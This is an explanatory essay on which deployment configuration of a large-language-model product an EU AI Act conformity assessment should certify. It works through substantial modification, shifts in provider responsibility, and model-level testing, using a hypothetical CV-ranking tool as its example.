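# Which deployment configuration should a conformity assessment certify?

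## What is assessed, and what can vary around one model

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices, lifts, toys and many other goods must complete one before selling them, and the CE marking on the product shows that they have done so. An outside body takes part in the assessment of some products, and the manufacturer assesses the rest alone. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and extends this procedure to certain uses of artificial intelligence.

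Conformity assessment suits goods with a settled design. A lift manufacturer can provide drawings and a sample, and later units are copies. But when products are built on a large language model, the same model usually runs with many combinations of instructions, filters, connected tools and server arrangements, and its behaviour can differ between them. Each combination is a deployment configuration, which includes everything fixed around the model when it runs. The assessor has to decide which configurations the assessment covers.

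### Models and systems

The Act treats models and systems separately. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. In practice, the model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of learned numbers, and the code that turns an input into an output. The system is the product a customer uses, and a GPAI model may be one of its parts.

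The legal definition of "conformity assessment" covers only high-risk AI systems. A company that releases a GPAI model has other duties. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes that set them out: Annex XI on technical documentation, Annex XII on information for firms that integrate the model into their own systems, and Annex XIII on the criteria for "systemic risk", which brings further risk duties for the most capable models.

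A firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is the product's provider, the party that places it on the market under its own name, and is responsible for the whole system. It often knows little about how the model was developed. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore requires the provider and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give.

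A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples. Or it may be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where that law requires a third-party assessment. In either case, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft harmonised standards on nearly all of these requirements and on conformity assessment itself.

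Some of these requirements depend little on configuration. A provider can keep good records of its training data whatever prompt the product runs with. But measuring accuracy and robustness requires running the system, and each run uses one particular configuration.

### The two routes

Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to see a test result before the product goes on sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system (QMS), the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its systems, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It also examines its technical documentation against the requirements and checks that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

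The other route involves a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body audits the QMS, which may cover several AI systems, and separately examines the technical documentation of the system being assessed. It may demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It then carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. The provider must report intended changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment.

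Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, a procedure called internal control. Article 43, as published by SpringLex, an online edition of EU law, requires this for systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include employment tools such as software that ranks CVs. Providers of biometric systems, under point 1, may choose internal control if they have applied the harmonised standards in full, and otherwise need a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

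Makers of Annex I products, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in their own product law, and the AI requirements become part of it. The 2026 amendment clarifies that an AI safety component does not by itself require third-party assessment. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment moved machinery out of this group to a separate track under the machinery regulation.

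The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for third-party assessments of certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also develops the underlying GPAI model. Products under Annex I are excluded. Notified bodies will still carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf.

### What papers result

On both routes the provider compiles technical documentation, which describes the system, its development, its testing and its risks, and then signs an EU declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up a declaration for each high-risk AI system and keep it for ten years. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists the required contents: the system's name and type, any further unambiguous reference that makes the system identifiable and traceable,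 and a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility.

A notified body issues a certificate only after examining the documentation under Annex VII. The certificate records the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for validity and the data needed to identify the system. It is valid for at most five years, according to SpringLex's *Article 44 Certificates*. A provider of a CV-ranking tool will never hold one, so "certifying" such a tool refers, in law, to the provider's own declaration.

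The CE marking comes last. For a system that customers reach online, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 48 CE marking* provides for a digital marking that users can easily find through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking.

The declaration and the certificate each refer to "the AI system", in the singular. The rules for both don't specify how precisely the provider must identify that system. A product name with a version number might be enough, and so might a full list of settings.

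### When the rules apply

Providers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, so the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's step-by-step *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) predates the change.

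The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers. Article 43, on the assessment routes, is in Section 5, so the delay does not formally apply to it. But until Section 2 takes effect, a provider has no applicable requirements to assess a system against.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The recitals to the amendment extend this grace period to later units of the same "type and model", as long as the design stays the same. That wording suits machines made on a production line, but it is much harder to apply when a provider releases a configurable AI system in November 2027 and rewrites its prompt the following spring.

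### The layers of a configuration

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads the CVs for a vacancy and ranks the applicants. The company licenses one GPAI model and keeps the same version. Six things around that model can vary.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's input. It sets the task, the criteria and the form of the answer. The company has 10 prompt templates, for job families such as nursing, warehouse work and accounting. A line telling the model to give weight to recent experience can change which candidate ranks first, and may count against people who took years off to care for children. The provider usually writes the template, though many products let customers add their own text. Because prompts are plain text, a team can edit one in minutes and may do so several times a week.

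The guardrail stack is the set of filters, classifiers and rules that screen the model's inputs and outputs. In the CV tool, an input filter might remove names, photographs and dates of birth, while an output check might block any explanation that mentions religion or pregnancy. The company offers three guardrail settings of increasing strictness. Providers normally choose the guardrails, sometimes adding them to filters that the model's supplier runs and does not describe in detail. Guardrails tend to change in bursts, after somebody finds a way round a filter or customers complain that it blocks legitimate material.

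EU legislators have already made these two layers legally relevant in another context. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, including systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Its recital 12 lists safe prompt design, runtime prompt guardrails and content filtering among the possible safeguards. The ban has no direct bearing on conformity assessment, but it implies that two products built on the same model can differ in legality because of their safeguards.

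Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a search engine or a database. The CV tool comes with four tool sets: no tools, access to the employer's personnel records, web search, and web search with the power to email applicants. With web search, text that nobody at the company has checked can affect the ranking, and with email, the system can act on its recommendations. The provider typically builds the connections and the customer switches them on. New connections may arrive every few months, but the information a tool draws on can change daily while the configuration stays the same. For systems that need a notified body, tools could affect who may carry out the assessment, since the new Annex XIV has one designation code for generative AI systems and another for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI".

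Sampling settings determine how the software picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks other tokens, so the same CV can get different results on two runs. The company uses 2 sampling settings, one with *T* close to zero and one with *T* = 0.7. Engineers at the provider usually choose these values early and don't change them, though some interfaces let customers do so.

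The remaining two layers belong to the serving setup, the hardware and software on which the model runs. Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Lowering it, called quantization, saves memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4. The company runs the model at 3 precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits). Rounding the weights changes the scores slightly, which sometimes changes the token chosen. The server operator, which may be a cloud firm or the model's supplier, chooses the precision. The operator can change it in response to cost and demand, and the provider may not be told.

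An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The company uses 2 inference engines. Even with identical weights and settings, they can produce different answers, because computers round after each operation and the order in which an engine adds numbers therefore affects the last digits of the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can reverse their ranking. Operators may update an engine every few weeks, mostly for speed, and few would consider an update a change to a recruitment product.

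### One product, 1,440 configurations

These options give 10 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 configurations of one model in one product. An eleventh prompt template would add 144 configurations, and a fourth guardrail setting would add 480. The company may never run most of them, but the count leaves out the type of hardware and the data behind the tools. If customers can write their own prompt text, there is no practical limit to the number of configurations.

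The technical documentation covers part of this variety. The European Commission's *Annex IV* includes the system's version, the versions of relevant software, the hardware the system is intended to run on, the forms the provider supplies it in, and any use of third-party pre-trained systems or tools. It also covers test reports and changes the provider has determined in advance. It does not name system prompts, guardrails or sampling settings. These probably belong under the broader headings of design specifications and system architecture, but a provider could describe them there in a general paragraph or option by option, and neither would be obviously wrong.

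So when the company signs its declaration for the CV tool, which of the 1,440 configurations has it shown to comply? There are four main views:

- Assess the model once, thoroughly, and let the products built on it rely on the result.
- Certify each exact configuration, because a test is evidence only about the combination that the testers ran.
- Certify a declared range, which the provider states in advance and supports with tests at selected points.
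- Certify the provider's control of changes, so that the assessment attaches to the procedures by which the company tests and approves every new configuration.

The choice between them depends largely on three factual questions: whether test results from one configuration hold in another, whether a few tested configurations can represent the rest, and whether anyone can tell that the system now running is the one that was assessed.

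## When the AI Act treats a changed system as a new one, and who then answers for it

All four views of what an assessment should cover have to work with the same legal rule on change. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that has already gone through a conformity assessment must go through a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the modified version is only used by an existing customer and never reaches another buyer. Any lesser change stays under the original declaration, so the rule also indirectly determines how far the first assessment reaches.

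### The definition

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made to an AI system after it has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered. The 2026 amendment did not change this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the whole Act, has the same wording as the 2024 text, and the official amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes only other parts of Article 3.

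The definition doesn't make clear how much foresight is enough. A provider could put one sentence about monthly prompt updates in its documentation, or describe each permitted edit and test the results. Either would be consistent with the definition. But the definition ties foresight to the assessment, so a product roadmap left out of it shouldn't count.

The word "affected" is also loose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation in Europe), notes that the definition is neutral about the direction of a change, and that a modification could even take a system out of the high-risk class. Read literally, the definition means that a prompt edit that makes a ranking fairer affects compliance too, though it would be strange to require a fresh assessment for that reason alone. Annex IV requires the provider to document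 the system's accuracy, including for specific groups of people, but the definition gives no figure for how far accuracy may move before compliance is "affected".

The provider has more control over the intended purpose, because it is defined by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales material and documentation. A new template for teaching jobs fits the CV tool's intended purpose if the provider describes that purpose as ranking applicants for advertised posts, but it may not fit if the instructions mention only nursing, warehouse work and accounting.

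The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention weights, prompts, filters or servers. Recital 128 mentions a change of operating system or software architecture, but only as an example. The provider therefore has to judge each change by its effect, so even a one-line prompt edit can be a substantial modification, and retraining a model may not be. The provider usually can't know the effect without running the new version, so if it hopes to avoid a new assessment, it still needs test results to justify skipping one.

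The high-risk requirements continue to apply after sale, so a change can be unlawful even if it is not a substantial modification. For example, the provider may be in breach if a planned update leaves the tool marking down older applicants.

### Changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) expressly provides that when a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The amendment did not change Article 43(4) or the documentation rules it relies on.

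Annex IV requires the provider's documentation to describe the predetermined changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant as it changes (point 2(f)). The documentation must also contain dated and signed test reports, including reports on those changes (point 2(g)). Schnurr reads the exemption as also requiring the system to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment as it learns.

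The CV tool does not continue to learn. Its weights are fixed, and people edit the prompts and filters around them. The exemption for continuous learning may therefore not cover it, but the definition already seems to exclude foreseen changes for every kind of system. On that reading, Article 43(4) clarifies how the definition applies to learning systems, where no person decides on each change. Point 2(f) isn't limited to learning systems either, and Schnurr treats the changes anticipated in the first assessment and the exemption for continuous learning as two separate grounds for avoiding a new assessment. One could object that the EU would not have written a special rule for learning systems if every provider could clear changes in advance. Because a provider with a fixed model can rely only on the general words "not foreseen or planned", it would be prudent to document its plans as thoroughly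 as if the exemption applied, much as makers of medical software do in their change plans.

### Who decides

If a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider does not decide alone, because point 4.7 of Annex VII, also unamended, requires the body to assess any change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose. This threshold is lower than the one in Article 3(23), which concerns changes that do affect compliance, and point 4.7 has no exception for changes the provider planned. The provider must report changes it discovers as well as those it intends. The body can approve a change and issue a supplement to the existing certificate instead of requiring a new conformity assessment. For a provider that edits prompts every week, supplements are probably more important than new assessments, although nothing in the annex suggests that its drafters expected supplements to be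 issued weekly.

The rules differ for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amended Article 43(3) applies some points of Annex VII to them, including the duty to submit changes to the quality management system, but not point 4.7. Changes to the product itself fall under the product's own law.

The provider of the CV tool assesses itself, so it also decides whether a change is substantial, and it bears the cost if the change is. Under point 6 of Annex IV, it must keep a description of relevant changes over the system's life. A market surveillance authority can later read that record and disagree with the provider's decision. The fine for breaching a provider's obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

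### Schnurr's layers and variants

Schnurr proposes that the Commission help providers with a list of the places where risky changes tend to occur. It has four layers:

- The model itself: fine-tuning on different data, further training on human feedback, distillation into a smaller model, or new types of input.
- The system around it: external tools, additional data sources, software that lets the model act as an agent, and revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities".
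- The safeguards: reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails, and altered safety thresholds.
- The organisation: different human oversight, or a transfer of monitoring or control between the provider and its customer.

The list explicitly includes prompts and filters but not sampling settings, numerical precision or inference engines, although it is only illustrative. The omission may reflect where policy experts expect trouble, and it leaves the serving setup without even informal guidance. The fourth layer has no counterpart among the six technical layers of the CV tool. For example, an employer that stops having a recruiter check the rankings changes the system's risk without changing any of its settings.

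The same paper contains a recruitment example close to the CV tool. A retailer buys a high-risk system that the vendor assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. The paper then takes the case apart into four milder variants:

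- The retailer keeps to external candidates but uses the system for every job it advertises.
- HR retrains the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using an interface that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying GPAI model with a newer version, which significantly alters accuracy.

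Schnurr does not settle the four cases. In the third, no code or training data has changed, yet the risk profile may have. In the fourth, the answer depends on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment. The paper's most useful observation is probably that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. Covering all job types and a range of scoring weights takes a vendor more work at the start and leaves it responsible for more of what its customers do. If it covers only one narrow setting, it saves that work, and many later changes then count as substantial modifications, often made by the customer.

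The paper's general advice is to keep routine updates outside the regime, so that firms aren't afraid to improve their systems. The paper belongs to a CERRE series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The views are the author's own and the members bear no responsibility for the contents, but companies that update software constantly benefit from a high threshold for treating a changed system as new.

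Schnurr also proposes a safeguard that goes against those interests: a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Suppose the CV tool's maker edits a template every month, and each edit lowers the share of qualified applicants with career breaks who reach the shortlist by half a percentage point. Each change is small compared with the previous month's version, but after a year the share is six points lower than in the version the company assessed. Comparing the tool with the assessed version fits Article 3(23) better, since the definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, but the Act does not require the provider to make that comparison on any schedule. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider the check and weigh it against the extra burden, but does not propose an interval.

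An update to one product can also affect others. In a hospital example from the same paper, one system rates the risk of surgery, and two others use its rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a pre-declared change plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The other two systems now receive ratings that mean something slightly different from those their vendors tested, and their performance may fall although nobody has updated them. Article 3(23) concerns a change to one AI system, and it is hard to say which of the three has changed.

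### Neighbouring tests and missing guidelines

The idea of a substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's 2022 notice on applying EU product rules, explains when a modified product counts as new. As Schnurr summarises it, three conditions must hold: someone has changed the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and the product is made available or, where relevant, put into service.

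The second condition is narrower than the AI Act's test. An edit that makes the CV tool more accurate would not increase risk, so it would not create a new product under the Blue Guide, but it could arguably meet the AI Act's test that "compliance is affected". Reading the Act in light of the Blue Guide would avoid this odd result. Schnurr ties the Act's concept to the older one, which supports this reading, but the guide is not binding.

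Under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer also need not repeat tests or write new documents on aspects that the modification did not affect, and a software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. If this approach carries over to the AI Act, a new assessment of the CV tool after a prompt edit would focus on ranking accuracy and bias and leave the training-data records alone. That would lower the cost of reassessment under every view, especially the view that each configuration needs its own certificate.

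The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, is a closer parallel. Like the AI Act, it treats a modification as substantial if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. In the Commission's draft guidance, as Schnurr describes it, a software update is substantial if it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new attack routes or scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks, and the draft gives examples of updates that are substantial and updates that are not. The Commission issued the final guidance in July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Schnurr values the draft more for its method than for its thresholds, because the law covers only cybersecurity. The thresholds would miss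 a prompt that puts carers at a disadvantage, for example, because it doesn't give attackers a new route.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, among other subjects. It sets no deadline for these, although it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. The Commission has published its guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. Those on substantial modification were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and they do not appear to have come out by the autumn. Providers of Annex III systems do not need them until 2 December 2027, but a company that wants to foresee the right changes in its first assessment has to design that assessment well before then.

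### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name or trademark on the system or makes a substantial modification after which the system remains high-risk. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk.

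An employer that rewrites the CV tool's prompt can fall into the second situation. If the vendor's assessment covered customer-written text within certain limits, and the employer stays within them, the Act does not treat the system as new and the vendor remains responsible for it. If the vendor assessed only its own ten templates, an employer's rewrite that affects compliance makes the employer the provider. The employer then needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a new conformity assessment. Few HR departments could meet these requirements, and some would not know they applied. The breadth of the vendor's first assessment therefore determines its customers' legal exposure as well as its own.

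The original provider then ceases to be the provider "of that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies that its other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
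- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The European Union's amending regulation also extended the fines for breaching a provider's other obligations to breaches of this duty and of the duty to have a written agreement with suppliers. Trade secrets and intellectual property remain protected, which will probably cause arguments about system prompts and filter rules.

A vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This option can protect the vendor of a general chatbot, but it does little for the maker of the CV tool, whose product is already high-risk. The chatbot vendor may still have to help, because Schnurr notes that suppliers have a separate duty to assist the makers of high-risk systems, with no such opt-out. Different rules, including a threshold based on computing power, determine when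 someone who modifies a GPAI model becomes a model provider.

The parties may not know that responsibility has moved. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor that serves thousands of customers through an API may also be unable to monitor what they build.

### Systems that never had an assessed baseline

The definition of a substantial modification compares a changed system with an assessed one, but many systems were never assessed. A general assistant sold for office work, for example, was never high-risk, so nobody carried out a conformity assessment and it has no assessed purpose. For such systems, the test in Article 25 depends only on purpose.

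The rule works well when somebody builds a product. In Schnurr's example, a company connects to a general chat system and writes a prompt template that turns a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose and so become its provider, even though it hasn't altered the chat system itself.

It works less well for everyday use. If a company licenses the same assistant for all its staff, recruiters might still rank candidates by hand but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some might ask it to compare skills and experience systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is enough to make the company a provider. A similar problem arises at a university if teachers use the assistant to generate sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of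 high-risk systems, while a high one would mean that an employer could build something very like the CV tool from saved prompts and never assess it.

If the vendor turns the assistant into an agent by adding planning and the use of external tools, the assistant may start contributing to a recruitment decision on its own while carrying out a broader task. Article 25 requires somebody to have modified the intended purpose, but here nobody has decided to do so. Schnurr asks the Commission to say how responsibility should be divided between the vendor and the organisation in which the agent acts.

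The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, and since classification depends heavily on intended purpose, they are the natural place for answers. The draft states that whether an AI system is a "safety component" depends only on the AI Act's own definition. The amendment has since rewritten that definition, so a component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to protect people or property from harm. Schnurr discusses the draft but still lists the general assistant and the agent among the questions that need guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), published in July, still lists the classification guidelines among the documents that the Commission must issue.

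Older systems also lack a baseline. Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market, but commentators have given different cut-off dates for the exemption. The original text set the date at 2 August 2026, which marked-up versions such as Osborne Clarke's still show as deleted text beside the new wording. The amended paragraph gives no calendar date for these systems and refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113".

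Chapter III has no single date of application. Its section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, and the section containing Article 43 follows the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. Only the postponed dates for the requirements and the providers' duties make sense as the cut-off, because recital 39 of the amendment says the paragraph is meant to protect systems already on the market before the relevant provisions apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also explains that the test is when the first unit went on the market. For the CV tool, the cut-off is therefore 2 December 2027.

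After that date, the test is whether there are "significant changes" in the system's design. This can't be the test in Article 3(23), which depends on what the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, because an old system had no such assessment. The Act doesn't define "significant changes". Annex IV includes a system's general logic and what it is designed to optimise for in its design specifications, which suggests that a prompt containing the ranking criteria is part of the design and a prompt that sets the report's font is not. EU medical device law has a similar transitional rule, and the official guidance on it provides a decision flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Schnurr recommends that guidance as a model for the AI Act in general, and it may fit Article 111(2) best.

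### Five changes to the CV tool

Suppose the company launches its tool in January 2028, after the requirements have started to apply, and its first assessment covers the 1,440 configurations from the previous section as a closed list. Five things then happen.

The company adds a line to the nursing template that favours recent experience. The new text is not on the list, so the company did not foresee it, and the need for a new assessment depends on the edit's effect. If tests show that nurses returning from parental leave now rank lower, the edit affects compliance and the company needs a new assessment before it goes live. If the ranking stays within the documented figures, the old declaration remains valid. If the first assessment had allowed changes to the criteria within stated limits, with test reports to support them, the company could have made any edit inside those limits without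 having to determine whether it affected compliance.

Next, some employers complain that they can't match rankings to applicants, so the company removes the filter that hides names. None of the three assessed guardrail settings removes this filter. It was a documented control against discrimination, so removing it is hard to describe as maintenance. The change is very probably a substantial modification, and the company remains the provider.

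If a customer switches on web search with email, the change is foreseen because that tool set is one of the four on the list, so the vendor answers for the result. But a vendor can list an option without having tested it. If it ran its tests only with the tools off, its declaration formally covers the new setting without any evidence to support it. If the customer instead connects its own video-interview analyser, it adds a new function and a new kind of data. This is close to Schnurr's original case, and the customer would probably become the provider.

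Another employer uses the tool to choose which of its own staff to promote. Recruitment and promotion are separate entries in point 4 of Annex III, and Schnurr suggests that a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. If the employer rewrites the prompt for this purpose, it becomes the provider. If it only uploads staff records instead of CVs, it is less certain to become the provider, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system and the software hasn't changed. Either way, the employer would be using the tool contrary to its instructions, which Article 26 forbids.

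Finally, the cloud firm that runs the model moves it from 16 bits to 4 at busy times. Four-bit operation is on the list, so the change is foreseen. A drop to 3 bits would not be foreseen, and it might or might not affect compliance. If it did, the cloud firm could become the provider of a recruitment product it did not know about, on a literal reading of Article 25, which refers to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. A regulator would more likely pursue the company whose name is on the tool. That company would point to its written agreement with the cloud firm, but the agreement might not mention precision.

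## First view: assess the model once

Only one of the five changes to the CV tool, the drop in numerical precision, changed the model's weights. The first view starts from that stability. A model costs far more to build than the prompts and filters around it, and it is used in many products. On this view, the model's developer should test it thoroughly, an authority or outside evaluator should check the work, and firms that build on the model should be able to rely on the result.

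### The case for testing upstream

A model's developer can run tests that its customers can't. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary EU code for model developers, sets out what a team needs to evaluate an advanced model. Where appropriate, the team should see the model's internal activations, its raw scores for each token and its written reasoning. It should also have the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never learned to refuse requests. Team members should have expertise in the risk they are evaluating, which might mean a PhD or three years' work in the field, and most evaluations should allow them at least 20 business days. The maker of the CV tool may hold a copy of the weights, but it won't have the unsafeguarded version or a specialist in biological weapons.

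The second reason is that dangerous capabilities come largely from training. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A system prompt can bring out a model's knowledge of pathogens or suppress it, but the model learned most of that knowledge in training. Testers can therefore look for the most harmful help the model gives under any prompt and with any tools they can devise. No product built on the model should exceed that maximum, so if the maximum is acceptable, one evaluation covers all 1,440 configurations of the CV tool, as well as products that nobody has designed yet.

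This is a strong argument for risks where less capability is safer, although it depends on the testers getting near the maximum. It doesn't work for a property such as fair ranking, because the best ranking a model can produce under an ideal prompt doesn't predict what it will produce with the warehouse template.

Assessing the model once also avoids duplicated work. If 2,000 firms built products on one model and each assigned one person to a 20-day evaluation, they would use 40,000 working days, or about 180 years of work, on much the same tests. Most would run the tests less well than the developer would. A firm that found a flaw in the weights would usually still have to ask the developer to fix it.

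Testing upstream can also involve external evaluators, which internal control of the CV tool does not. Developers who sign the code must generally have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test their models. They don't need external evaluators if they can show that the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

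### Who comes near this view

Nobody seems to hold this view so strongly that they want a model assessment to replace every product assessment. The AI Act keeps both kinds of assessment. Its recital 101 (European Commission, *Recital 101*) gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility" because many other products may depend on their models, but it concludes that they should supply information to the firms downstream.

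Samwald and colleagues probably come closest to this view, since their Safety and Security chapter applies only to models. Yet its recitals require signatories to consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing resources available at runtime, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable, because they can change how well safeguards work. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, welcomed the chapter as an incentive for the leading developers to adopt safer practices. It supports strong duties for models but does not settle how much a product assessment could then omit.

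In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend regulating the uses and impacts of AI rather than making the model the main target. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use has its own risks. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, and such features are poor proxies for harm. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow.

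A defender of the first view could reply that some dangers exist however the model is used. A model that can plan a cyberattack is a concern whoever builds on it. This reply seems right for the four risks in the code, but it doesn't help much with recruitment, where the harm is a qualified person being left off the shortlist.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The Act's rules for GPAI models already partly implement the first view. Under Article 53 (European Commission, *Article 53*), every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

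The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that second package, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the relevant software versions, the means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include evaluation results. This is awkward for the first view, because the firm that is supposed to rely on the tests has no express right to see the results.

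The firm can ask for further information. Signatories may have to provide it within 14 days if it is relevant to integration and helps the firm comply with the Act, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The supplier can still protect trade secrets. A request from the CV tool's maker for bias test results would seem to qualify, though the supplier might send only a summary. Suppliers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either package unless the model carries systemic risk.

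CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) suggests sharing information through existing contracts. Some of it would be public, some would be confidential between the parties, and the most sensitive material would go only to regulators. The first view would need a similar arrangement, because testing a model once can save others effort only if the supplier shares the results.

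Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, and ensure cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission expects only a small number of providers to be affected. The CV tool's model may well fall below the line. For many language models, training compute is roughly

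*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. With 70 billion parameters and, say, 15 trillion tokens, *C* is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless the Commission classed it as systemic on other grounds, Article 55 would not apply to this model. Its provider would have to document the results of its evaluation under Article 53, but that article prescribes no particular tests.

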